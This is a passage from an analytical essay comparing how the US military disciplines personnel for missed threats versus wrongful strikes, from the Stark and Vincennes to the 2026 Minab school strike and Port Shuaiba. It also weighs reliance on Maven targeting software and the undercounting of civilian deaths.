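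Their decision may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Baldor (2022), in *Pentagon spokesman John Kirby holds briefing on failures in 2020 Manda Bay*, quotes General Stephen Townsend, the head of Africa Command, on another problem with the warnings. A vague report had mentioned a plan to attack United Nations aircraft, and the people who saw it did not connect it with the unmarked contract planes at Manda Bay. "We get these every day", Townsend said of reports that al-Shabaab would attack, and most of the attacks never happen. An analyst who dismissed every such report would usually have been right, but would have been wrong about the attack in January 2020.

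Everyone Funk found negligent belonged to the Air Force. He recommended that the Air Force decide what to do with them and review their evaluations and awards from the period. Defense officials told Baldor that eight people received administrative punishment. The eight ranged from junior enlisted airmen to officers below the rank of general, and their punishments included written reprimands and loss of certification. The Air Force did not name any of them, and defense officials would not tell Task & Purpose whether anyone had lost a command.

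Funk looked at officers as high as Africa Command. For the senior officers he cleared, he found that the information that might have led them to act had stopped at least one level below them. This is fair to each of them, since a general cannot act on a report that never arrives. But it shifts blame down to the last person who had the information, such as a reviewer who closed the file on a target.

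### Tower 22

Tower 22 was a small American outpost in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. A drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit its living quarters at about 5:35 a.m. and killed Sergeants William Rivers, Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett. The Army later counted more than 100 others injured, according to Task & Purpose's *10 New York soldiers receive Purple Heart for injuries*.

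The first explanation was that nobody could have seen the attack coming. The Intercept (2024) cited a preliminary finding that the drone was never detected, probably because it flew too low for an outdated radar. An airman who had served at the site the year before said the radar was broken 80 percent of the time.

The full Army report gave a different account. The Washington Post (2025) obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, although the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. Shortly after 4 a.m. the base received an intelligence report that a militia channel on Telegram had posted about plans for a drone attack. The second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant". At 5:31 a screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team was using its best camera to follow an American drone that was coming in to land. Nobody assessed the unknown object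 as a threat or told people to take cover, and it exploded four minutes later.

Members of the watch team told investigators that they had not seen a drone on their screens. They remembered two objects, which they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter. This partly resembles people rejecting a machine nomination, but the radar did not classify what it found, so it could not recommend anything. The team also risked less by responding, since a false alarm would have sent 350 people to the bunkers and disturbed their sleep, while a reviewer who wrongly approves a strike may kill a family.

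The investigators put much of the blame on the operations center. They also found exhausted troops on 12-hour shifts, inadequate drills, and an enlisted leader in charge of a night crew that "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Decisions at a much higher level also contributed. Four months earlier Army Central, the headquarters for Army operations in the Middle East, had refused the base a system that could shoot down drones, because it had only one available and troops in the United States needed it for training. Army Central also denied a request for a better radar.

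There is little evidence on discipline. Officials told the Sanders family that four officers faced disciplinary action, but the report does not include their names or the punishment. If the family's account is right, discipline extended beyond the enlisted leader of the night shift. Army Central did not answer when the Post asked who had refused the air defense system, so there is no way to tell whether that person was one of the four.

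### How the two records compare

At least some formal discipline followed five of the six attacks, if the Sanders family's account is correct. Central Command's assessors recorded no discipline in the 216 credible cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria. These figures are not comparable, because the 216 cases include many obscure strikes that killed one or two people, while the six attacks all made the news.

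It is fairer to compare only famous cases. Two more attacks then belong on the list of missed threats: the 2021 bombing at Abbey Gate in Kabul, which investigators called "not preventable", according to the Press Herald, and the drone strike on Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Neither has led to any known discipline for failing to stop the attack, so the total is five of eight missed threats that led to discipline. Among the famous wrongful strikes, two of seven did: Belgrade and Kunduz led to discipline, while Hawija, Tokhar, al-Jadida, Baghuz and Kabul apparently did not. If both errors led to discipline equally often, a gap at least this large, with missed threats punished more often, would still appear by chance about one time in five.

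Militaries probably do punish missed threats more often than wrongful strikes, but the famous cases alone are weak evidence. The gap also narrows after accounting for reversals, since the Wanat reprimands were all reversed. The military punished 16 people after the Kunduz hospital strike, the most in any of these cases and twice as many as after Manda Bay. It sent five of the 16 home, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

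Two cases from Austin's time as defense secretary allow a closer comparison, though they differ in many ways. In December 2021 he approved changes to strike procedures after the Kabul drone strike. *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reports that the generals who advised him recommended no discipline. Three months later, when the Pentagon announced the results of the Manda Bay review, eight people had been through the Air Force's disciplinary process.

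Rank also affects who is punished, but less consistently than critics suggest. The Manda Bay punishments did not reach any generals, and Mattis thought the Niger reprimands fell too heavily on junior people. But the Camp Bastion attack ended the careers of two generals.

Officers who at first escape blame for a missed threat may still be disciplined later, often after a second review. The first inquiry at Wanat led to no punishments. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that no inquiry into the Camp Bastion attack had examined the commanders' responsibility before Amos asked for another. At Manda Bay, punishments were announced 26 months after the attack. The Port Shuaiba inquiry may also prove to be only the first. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the Army would still investigate possible misconduct there.

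No one is known to have received any of these sanctions for declining to strike a target. Evidence on whether officials are punished for that has to come from cases in which they had an enemy in view and decided not to fire.

### People who decided not to strike

The best-known of these decisions concern Osama bin Laden. Congress and the president set up the 9/11 Commission to investigate the attacks of September 2001. Its 2004 report describes several occasions when US officials thought they knew where bin Laden was and considered firing cruise missiles.

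In December 1998 intelligence indicated that Osama bin Laden was in a house in Kandahar. Senior officials decided against a strike because they doubted the intelligence and feared killing civilians and damaging a nearby mosque. In February 1999 he was reportedly visiting a desert hunting camp, but visitors from the United Arab Emirates were also there, and a strike might have killed an Emirati prince. Bin Laden left the camp before any strike took place.

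The best of these chances came in May 1999, when CIA sources reported on his movements around Kandahar for five days and nights. Military officers thought the intelligence was about as good as it would ever get and expected an order to fire, but none came. Officials later gave the Commission different accounts of why. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, remembered a single uncorroborated source and a risk to civilians. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, remembered that the decision in such cases had been Tenet's.

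In the officials' defense, the Commission noted that their caution in December 1998 seemed to have been justified, because bin Laden had left his room unexpectedly and the missiles would have missed him. It also thought officials might have been more cautious in May 1999 because the CIA was under fierce criticism for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade days earlier.

A message from the time supports that reading. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit wrote to a colleague that the other senior officials were leaving the decision to Tenet. He took this to mean that the agency would "hang alone" if the attack missed. This is the view of one frustrated official who wanted the strike, but it is direct evidence that people were thinking about blame for a failed strike while they considered a target. The fear of blame probably favored rejecting the strike in this case.

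Nobody appears to have been formally punished for these decisions, even after bin Laden's organization killed nearly 3,000 people. Tenet stayed in his post until 2004. The CIA's inspector general later recommended that a board consider whether Tenet and other officials should answer for failings before the attacks, but these were failings in how they had managed counterterrorism work. The agency's next director declined to convene a board. The officials faced harsh public criticism, though, some of it over the missed chances. Arguing for a strike did not protect Michael Scheuer, who ran the bin Laden unit and was out of that job before the end of 1999, whatever the reasons.

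The other famous case dates from 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan. A Predator drone followed a convoy thought to be carrying Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban. Later that month, Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker that the operators had to ask Central Command for permission to fire, and that General Tommy Franks refused after his military lawyer objected. Later accounts put more weight on the danger to civilians around the building where the convoy stopped, and describe a missile that hit a vehicle outside. Omar escaped and lived for more than a decade afterward.

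If Hersh is right, a lawyer advised against a strike, a commander listened, and a very valuable target escaped, which is almost exactly the situation that the argument about reviewers requires. There is no public sign that the lawyer suffered for it. Franks went on to command the invasion of Iraq, and in December 2004 he and Tenet received the Presidential Medal of Freedom at the same ceremony.

There appears to be no public case of the US military or the CIA formally punishing a reviewer for rejecting or delaying a target. The closest older example is probably the captain of the USS Stark, who lost his command after an Iraqi jet hit his frigate in 1987. However, he had failed to defend his own ship from an approaching aircraft rather than declined a nominated target.

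This absence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the officials in the famous cases were far more powerful than a targeting analyst. A commander who finds an analyst too hesitant can write a lukewarm evaluation or move the analyst to another desk, and no inquiry would record it. Hersh's sources described Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld as furious that Franks did not take the shot. Officers who heard about that may have concluded that holding fire could hurt their careers, even if no one was reprimanded.

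## Three pairs of errors by the same forces

The missed threats and wrongful strikes compared so far come from different wars, services and decades, so differences in discipline could have many causes besides the kind of error. On three occasions, US forces missed a threat and carried out a wrongful strike close together. The two errors were less than fourteen months apart in the Persian Gulf, three days apart in Kabul, and one day apart in the war with Iran.

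The two errors in each pair share an era and much of the chain of command. The people, their jobs and the degree of fault differ, and three pairs is a very small sample. But the pairs allow a closer look at why the military did or did not punish someone, and two of them also give some evidence on whether the first error influenced the second.

### The Stark and the Vincennes, 1987–88

In the late 1980s Iran and Iraq were each attacking ships that traded with the other, and the US Navy kept warships in the Gulf. On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet flew toward one of them, the frigate USS Stark. An American radar plane had reported the jet, and the frigate's crew tracked it on their own radar. Iraq was not an enemy and its pilots often flew this way to hunt for tankers, so nobody was very alarmed.

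The pilot fired two Exocet missiles, which killed 37 sailors. The crew twice asked him by radio to identify himself, but the first missile was probably already in the air. They never fired back, and the ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, was on standby.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that the rules of engagement had allowed the ship to defend itself and that the captain, Glenn Brindel, had not prepared it to do so. Sharp recommended a court-martial. The Navy removed Brindel from command, but the admiral who decided the case chose nonjudicial punishment over a trial. Brindel received a letter of reprimand, as did Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge of the ship's weapons during the attack. Both left the Navy. The second-in-command got a milder letter.

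The military also revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said a year later that the new version clarified that captains could act against an aircraft or ship that showed hostile intent. Their superiors stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at, and that protecting their ships and crews was their duty.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gunfight with small Iranian boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The airliner did not answer their radio warnings, many of which went out on a military frequency that airliners did not monitor. About seven minutes after takeoff the captain, Will Rogers, shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

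The Vincennes carried Aegis, one of the most advanced radar and computer systems in the world. The system's recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members had told Rogers that the plane was descending toward the ship and transmitting a military aircraft's code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread it. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

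The design of the displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens showed an aircraft's position and heading, but an operator had to read its altitude from a small separate display. That display gave only the current figure, so the operator had to compare successive numbers to tell whether the plane was climbing. Fogarty's team thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft at the airport, picked up because an operator had left his equipment pointed there.

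This was nearly the opposite of automation bias, because the machine had the right data and people overrode it with what they had told each other. An officer in the control room called out that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged him, but the warnings of a descending fighter continued.

Rogers kept his command. Fogarty did not recommend disciplining him, and Crowe considered his decision reasonable because he had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and firing. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci decided against even a mild letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defenses. In 1990 Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his time in command, and the air defense officer received a commendation. The US government expressed regret and in 1996 agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

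Captain Brindel was too slow to see a threat, and he lost 37 of his sailors and his career. Captain Rogers saw a threat that did not exist, killed 290 foreign civilians and received a medal. But their circumstances also differed. Brindel had a long time to prepare on a fairly quiet evening, while Rogers had minutes, in the middle of a fight, and his crew had given him false information. An admiral who cared only about negligence might also have treated Brindel more harshly.

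The official account of the Vincennes was incomplete, which weakens that defense. The Pentagon published a censored version of Fogarty's report 47 days after the shootdown, which is fast by later standards. But that version did not disclose that the cruiser had been in Iranian territorial waters when it fired, which became widely known only after Newsweek and ABC News investigated in 1992. Commander David Carlson, who captained the frigate USS Sides nearby, wrote in the naval journal Proceedings in 1989 that Rogers had been too aggressive in the weeks before the shootdown. Readers of the official report in 1988 could easily conclude that Rogers had done nothing to bring on the fight, but he may have had a choice about being in it.

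A single case cannot show whether Brindel's punishment made Rogers quicker to fire. Rogers certainly knew about the Stark, as every captain in the Gulf did. But after the Stark, the Navy both punished a captain for waiting and told the others not to wait. Even a captain who cared nothing for his career would have fired sooner under the new guidance, so we cannot separate the effect of the punishment from that of the guidance.

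Carlson's own conduct is some evidence that fear of becoming the next Brindel did not push captains strongly toward firing. He had the same guidance and knew Brindel's example. He watched the same aircraft, heard that it was supposed to be an F-14, and judged it no threat to his ship, partly because F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. His decision was easier, though, because he was not in a gunfight and the plane was not flying toward him.

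### Abbey Gate and the Kabul drone strike, 2021

In August 2021 American troops were evacuating people through Kabul's airport as the Taliban took over the city. On 26 August an Islamic State suicide bomber attacked the crowd at Abbey Gate, one of the airport's entrances, and killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard. The military believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

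A strike cell in Qatar had watched Ahmadi's car on video for eight hours. *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, directly linked the strike to the Abbey Gate bombing. Said found that the bombing had contributed to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the cell suspected the car, ordinary errands looked like preparations for a bombing.

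This is the clearest statement by any official in the three pairs that a missed threat helped to cause a wrongful strike. But Said's finding concerns how the cell read the evidence, and he did not report that anyone approved the strike because they feared blame for a second attack. People who have just lost 13 colleagues, and who have intelligence that more bombers are coming, have an obvious reason to take the driver of a white Corolla for a bomber, even if the military never punishes anyone. Any fear of blame would have had the same effect, so one cannot tell from this case whether it played a part.

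Said found no violation of the law. He also reported that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, though he thought the people watching could easily have missed it. One of his proposals was assigning someone in the strike cell to argue against the prevailing view. This is a sensible remedy for confirmation bias but would do less about fear of blame.

The two senior generals who reviewed the report recommended no discipline. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, then attributed the strike to a breakdown in process and execution. He ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership as causes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. When reporters asked whether lower-level commanders could still punish someone, Kirby referred them to the same two generals. No punishment has become public since. Steven Kwon, the head of Ahmadi's aid group, called the decision not to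 discipline anyone "shocking".

The Pentagon acknowledged the mistake on 17 September 2021, a week after a New York Times investigation identified Ahmadi. Documents that the newspaper later obtained by suing Central Command showed that military analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, and had concluded within hours that it had killed three children. Without the newspaper's investigation, the military might have continued to describe the strike as a successful attack on a car bomb.

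Nobody is known to have been disciplined for failing to stop the Abbey Gate bombing either. The first Army-led inquiry, published in redacted form in February 2022, concluded that the troops at the gate could not have prevented the bombing without abandoning much of the evacuation. Many survivors and relatives did not accept this conclusion.

The most serious challenge came from Sergeant Tyler Vargas-Andrews, a Marine sniper who lost an arm and a leg in the explosion. He testified to Congress in March 2023 that his team had seen a man who matched a description of the bomber and had asked for permission to shoot. According to Vargas-Andrews, the battalion commander said he did not know who had the authority, and the team never received permission.

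If the man the snipers had seen was the bomber, the battalion commander acted like a cautious target reviewer who holds a nomination, and about 180 people died. Central Command ordered a second review, which reported in April 2024. Its investigators identified the bomber, compared his picture with photographs of the man the snipers had seen, and concluded that they were different people. On their account, permission to fire would have led to a wrongful killing in a crowd. Vargas-Andrews and some of the families remained unconvinced. There is no public record of any sanction against the battalion commander, just as no sanctions are known in other cases where officials declined to strike.

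One Marine, Lieutenant Colonel Stuart Scheller, was court-martialed in connection with the attack, for posting videos that criticized senior leaders and demanded accountability. He pleaded guilty to charges that included contempt toward officials, and was reprimanded and fined $5,000 of his pay. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered another review of the withdrawal and put Scheller on the panel. No sanction from that review is publicly known.

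The attack also later affected the career of at least one senior officer. Christopher Donahue, who had commanded the 82nd Airborne Division at the airport, was due for promotion to four-star general in late 2024. A senator briefly held up the promotion, and press accounts linked the delay to the withdrawal. The Senate then confirmed him.

Neither error led to formal discipline, the usual measure of blame, but the missed attack at Abbey Gate got more attention than the Kabul strike. The military reexamined Abbey Gate twice after its first inquiry, and Congress held hearings at which the wounded and the bereaved testified. After Said's report and the two generals' review, no comparable inquiry reexamined who was at fault for the Kabul strike. An officer comparing the two could reasonably conclude that neither error leads to a reprimand, but that a missed attack on Americans can bring renewed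 scrutiny for years.

### The Minab school, 28 February 2026

The third pair comes from the first two days of the war with Iran, and this time the wrongful strike came first. On 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* puts the toll at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, and calls the strike the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century. Other counts are higher, including the Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175, reported in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

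The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's military. The US targeting database still listed the building as a naval facility, though commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

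In 2019 an intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noted changes at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). But the analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and it never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years and did not update the record either.

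This detail makes it harder to hold one person responsible. The analyst in 2019 arguably did the job properly, or at least half of it. The later analysts could have corrected the record, but they may not have been able to see the remark. The officers who prepared the strike had some reason to trust the database they used. The sequence fits the military's usual explanation for wrongful strikes, an accumulation of small failures.

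Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times about further failures. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to finalize targets. Some Central Command staff also relied too heavily on the artificial intelligence in Maven, which combines more than 150 kinds of data.

The site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Work on target lists, which used to take hours, took several minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know why the staff expected this.

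Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. One person familiar with the work said these have already caught some anomalies.

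Palantir's reply may well be correct under the contract, but the reviewers thought the software was checking the data, while the company thought the reviewers were. Nobody checked whether the target was a school, so nobody had to decide that a school was an acceptable target.

Anonymous sources gave a different emphasis in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In their account, people failed to recognize changes in satellite imagery and either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search might have been enough to find the school. The two accounts conflict less than the headline suggests. People created the bad record and failed to correct it, and other people then trusted software that was not built to catch it. Even if a different program might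 have found the school, that does not excuse how Central Command used the one it had.

A civilian-harm specialist might also have caught the error. These specialists map where civilians live and work around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. None reviewed Minab before the strike. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Hegseth had cut the teams, reducing Central Command's from ten people to one, and planners had also decided not to involve the group. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about this site. A specialist who began from the same database might also have missed the school, though a map of the civilian surroundings should show a school.

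The officials described haste, bad records and misplaced trust in software, which is closer to automation bias than to an effect of unequal blame. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a reviewer had doubts about the school but approved it for fear of being blamed if it turned out to be a naval base. But few people would tell an investigator that they had approved a target to protect their careers, and the report might contain more than the officials disclosed.

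The legal conclusions so far are harsher than those after most wrongful strikes. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike, and another US attack on the same day, amounted to war crimes. It wrote that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". That wording suggests recklessness rather than an honest mistake. The mission cannot punish anyone, and the Pentagon declined to comment on its report.

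Human Rights Watch had already argued in March that such a mistake was not blameless, and had called on the United States to discipline or prosecute those responsible, though it is unclear who that would be.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the military's own inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted the results in April, and they then went to Central Command for review. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* recounts a CNN report from July that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. That month President Trump told Fox News that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. According to the officials, some people at the Pentagon had known within hours that the missiles were American.

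By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not come out until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was still under way. A provision in the House defense bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but this may not help much if the Pentagon never calls the report complete. There is no sign that the Pentagon has since released the report or disciplined anyone.

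### Port Shuaiba, 1 March 2026

The Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait hit their operations center the next morning, 1 March. The Army had recently moved their unit, the 103rd Sustainment Command, from a nearby base to the commercial port at Shuaiba to spread out troops Iran might attack. The planners thought a civilian port would deter Iran from striking, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers spent more than two and a half hours in bunkers that morning. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their protective gear and went back to work. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later.

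There had been many warnings about the site, though none about this particular drone. *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that soldiers told CBS News they had seen US intelligence before the war that placed the port on an Iranian target list. The Associated Press found in the soldiers' sworn statements that small drones hovered over the port the night before the attack and some exploded nearby. Major Billy Key reported the drones up the chain of command and knew of no action that followed.

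Several soldiers said the unit had also tried and failed to get a system that could stop drones, and one recalled the Army's answer that it was "not a priority" for the site. The Army turned down a request for overhead cover for the tin-roofed operations center because another location needed the materials more. According to IBTimes UK, Major Stephen Ramsbottom alleged in his whistleblower complaint that people had raised the drone threat with a commanding general at least three times and that "Each warning was dismissed".

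In the generals' defense, Major General John Hinson, who oversaw logistics, and Brigadier General Clint Barnes, who led the 103rd, were carrying out orders from Army Central and Central Command. Whoever allocated drone defenses had to leave at least one site without them. Hinson also told investigators that the unit had practiced for drone attacks and had adequate bunkers and barriers 12 to 15 feet high around the building. But barriers do not help much against a drone that comes from above, and one soldier told investigators that the bunker he used had no doors.

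In International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*, Ramsbottom calls the attack a tactical failure by the Army, its leadership "and myself". The day after the attack, Hegseth had described the drone as a "squirter" that got through and hit a fortified operations center. If the center was fortified and the drone was a stray, there was little to investigate.

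The Army finished its inquiry in June but did not start briefing the families until mid-November. The nearly 400-page report became public only because journalists obtained it in December, with more than 50 pages completely blacked out. In the unredacted parts, the investigators suggested commendations for the soldiers' response and no discipline for anyone.

A US official had attributed this to the inquiry's focus on facts rather than wrongdoing, but the Associated Press later added that the investigators had orders to report any "failures or misconduct" they found. The military sets a high bar for such findings, and the decision to put soldiers at the port could pass as a reasonable choice that went wrong. So the investigators were able to find fault, but they were not looking very hard for it. A second review with broader orders could still find more, as one did at Manda Bay.

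Army Central initiated the inquiry, though it had also ordered the move to the port, and then sent its own deputy commander to brief the families. Similarly, Central Command carried out the Minab attack, ordered the investigation and took charge of reviewing the results, though Cooper did bring in a general from outside. This doesn't prove that anyone protected a colleague in either case, but a command that investigates itself has little reason to ask whether its own orders were the mistake.

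Further sanctions are still possible. Senator Richard Blumenthal has demanded a classified briefing and all assessments of the port's defenses, and Democrats have said they will investigate the conduct of the war once they control Congress in 2027. The Army could also punish people without announcing it, as it often does with lesser penalties.

### Whether the first contrast recurs

| Error | Killed | Known sanctions | What the public got |
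|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | 37 US sailors | Captain removed, two reprimands, one milder letter | Redacted report the same year |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 290 people on an airliner | None | Redacted report after 47 days |
| Abbey Gate, 2021 | 13 US service members, about 170 Afghans | None for failing to stop the attack | Redacted report after five months, second review in 2024 |
| Kabul strike, 2021 | 10 Afghan civilians | None | Summary of findings, other documents after a lawsuit |
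| Minab, 2026 | More than 150 people, at least 123 of them children | None | No official report |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | 6 US soldiers | None | Redacted report obtained by journalists after nine months |

The contrast between Brindel and Rogers does not recur in the two later pairs. As far as is publicly known, the military has not formally punished anyone for either error in those pairs. The Stark and the Vincennes are a real example of a military punishing a missed threat and forgiving a wrongful strike, but the example is 38 years old, and the closest modern equivalents do not match it.

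The US military disciplined people over Manda Bay after the Abbey Gate bombing, so it had not stopped punishing missed threats by then. This is an obvious problem for the simplest reading, that the military has become lenient toward both missed threats and wrongful strikes, or at least toward the kinds that make the news.

A better explanation might be how easily an error can be traced to one person. The Navy has a strong tradition that a captain answers for whatever happens to the ship, and the failure to defend the Stark took place on board, in front of the people whose job was to prevent it. At Abbey Gate and Port Shuaiba, decisions made several levels up the chain of command exposed the troops. To punish the local commander for being at the port, the Army would have had to explain why his superiors sent him there. This would also account for Minab, where many people passed the error along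 over seven years or more. But it does not account for Rogers, who himself gave the order to fire.

None of the three wrongful strikes, which spanned 38 years and very different presidents, led to any known discipline. Missed threats led to sanctions in one case of three, so approving a strike is still somewhat safer for a reviewer than rejecting it. That difference is much smaller than the one between a ruined career and a medal, and it rests on the case of a captain who was punished for not defending his ship. Nobody at Abbey Gate or Port Shuaiba is known to have suffered for rejecting a target, and later evidence suggests that the one commander accused of holding fire on a bomber was right to do so.

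## Why the two errors are judged differently

Two errors can kill the same number of people and still put the people who made them at very different risk. With D for discovery, A for tracing the error to a person, F for a finding of fault and S for the severity of the sanction, the formula for expected blame is:

*B = D × A × F × S*

Each chance applies only to errors that passed the previous step, so the chances multiply, and modest differences at each step can produce a large difference in expected blame. If a missed threat is twice as likely as a wrongful strike to be discovered, twice as likely to then be traced to a named person, and twice as likely to then be judged a fault, its expected blame is eight times as high, even if the sanctions are identical.

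### Discovery

When an attack kills soldiers, their own side usually knows within minutes. The unit counts its dead, the service notifies the families, and somebody has to explain what happened. After an airstrike, the people who fired may know only what a camera shows them.

The best field measurement of the difference comes from *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times investigation by Azmat Khan and the sociologist Anand Gopal. They chose three areas of northern Iraq that Iraqi forces had recently retaken from the Islamic State: a small town center, a suburban area and a crowded neighborhood of eastern Mosul. They visited the sites of all 103 airstrikes there during the group's rule, and for each one they interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments and compared satellite images from before and after. They found that one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate in the coalition's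 own data. The coalition had recorded civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or about one in 157.

Some of the 103 strikes were the Iraqi air force's, so Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates to US Air Force analysts, who compared them with the coalition's strike log. The analysts counted a site as a probable coalition strike if the log had a strike within 50 meters of it. Thirty sites met that limit, and six of those strikes had killed at least 21 civilians in total. With a limit of 600 meters, 65 sites qualified, and 15 of those strikes had killed at least 54 civilians in total. With either limit, about one in five of the probable coalition strikes had killed civilians.

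The figure of 31 probably overstates the undercount for Iraq as a whole. All three areas sampled were built up, while the official total includes strikes on fighters in open country, where there were fewer civilians. But the sample left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths. A strike that killed civilians was also not necessarily wrongful. The Islamic State had fighters or facilities near about a third of the deadly strikes. Khan and Gopal could find no target near about half of the deadly strikes, or roughly one in ten of all the strikes they examined.

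Other estimates give a smaller gap. Airwars put the Iraqi toll by October 2017 at up to 3,000, six times the coalition's figure. For the battle of Raqqa in Syria, Airwars and Amnesty International counted at least 1,600 dead civilians, more than ten times the US tally, according to The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians* (2019). Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, objected that its critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. His objection is fair when researchers make estimates from a distance, but weak when they have investigated the sites in person. Together, the estimates suggest that the military had acknowledged between a thirtieth and a sixth of the harm.

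Many claims failed at the first step, when assessors looked for a matching strike in the log. An Air Force captain told Khan and Gopal that investigators had the coordinates of every coalition strike. But the nearest logged strike to a water plant in Qaiyara was 600 meters away, even though the coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant. Assessors also had trouble with place names. GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* describes a claim of 30 deaths in a Mosul neighborhood called Siha, which reviewers dropped because they couldn't find the place, although Google Maps listed it as "Sihah".

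Reliance on video was another obstacle to confirming civilian deaths. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, a reprint of Khan's later article, describes the assessment of a planned strike in Mosul that killed 16 civilians. The assessors rejected the claim of civilian deaths because the 82 seconds of footage taken after the strike showed no dead civilians. The Pentagon accepted the claim more than three years later, after repeated inquiries from the newspaper. Site visits can correct this kind of mistake, but the earlier figures show that they were rare. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) points out that it took a visit to find the corpses on the lower floors after the al-Jadida strike in Mosul.

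The newest official figures are better in that assessors confirmed some deaths within a year. In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) acknowledged that three strikes in Yemen in April 2025 had killed 153 civilians. Because the area was contested, nobody visited the sites or interviewed witnesses, and assessors relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. Deaths from a very large strike can evidently come to light without a visit, but those from smaller strikes can take far longer. The same report adds eight civilians killed in an Iraqi town in January 2018 and a teenager killed by an airstrike in Somalia that April. By the time the department admits deaths this late, the people who approved the strike have probably changed posts several times.

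Discovery also depends on the people who might be blamed. Mahanty found that 88% of the cases that the coalition judged credible in Iraq and Syria between 2015 and 2017 came from internal reports. The four factors are therefore not independent, since harsher punishment would raise S but might lower D.

In the earlier comparison of famous cases, five of eight missed threats and two of seven wrongful strikes led to discipline. That comparison leaves out wrongful strikes that never came to light. If only a tenth of wrongful strikes come to light, the rate of discipline for them falls from two in seven to about three in a hundred. The true rate is probably lower still, because obscure strikes lead to discipline less often than famous ones. The same is presumably true of obscure attacks on troops, so this calculation doesn't estimate the real gap between the two rates of discipline.

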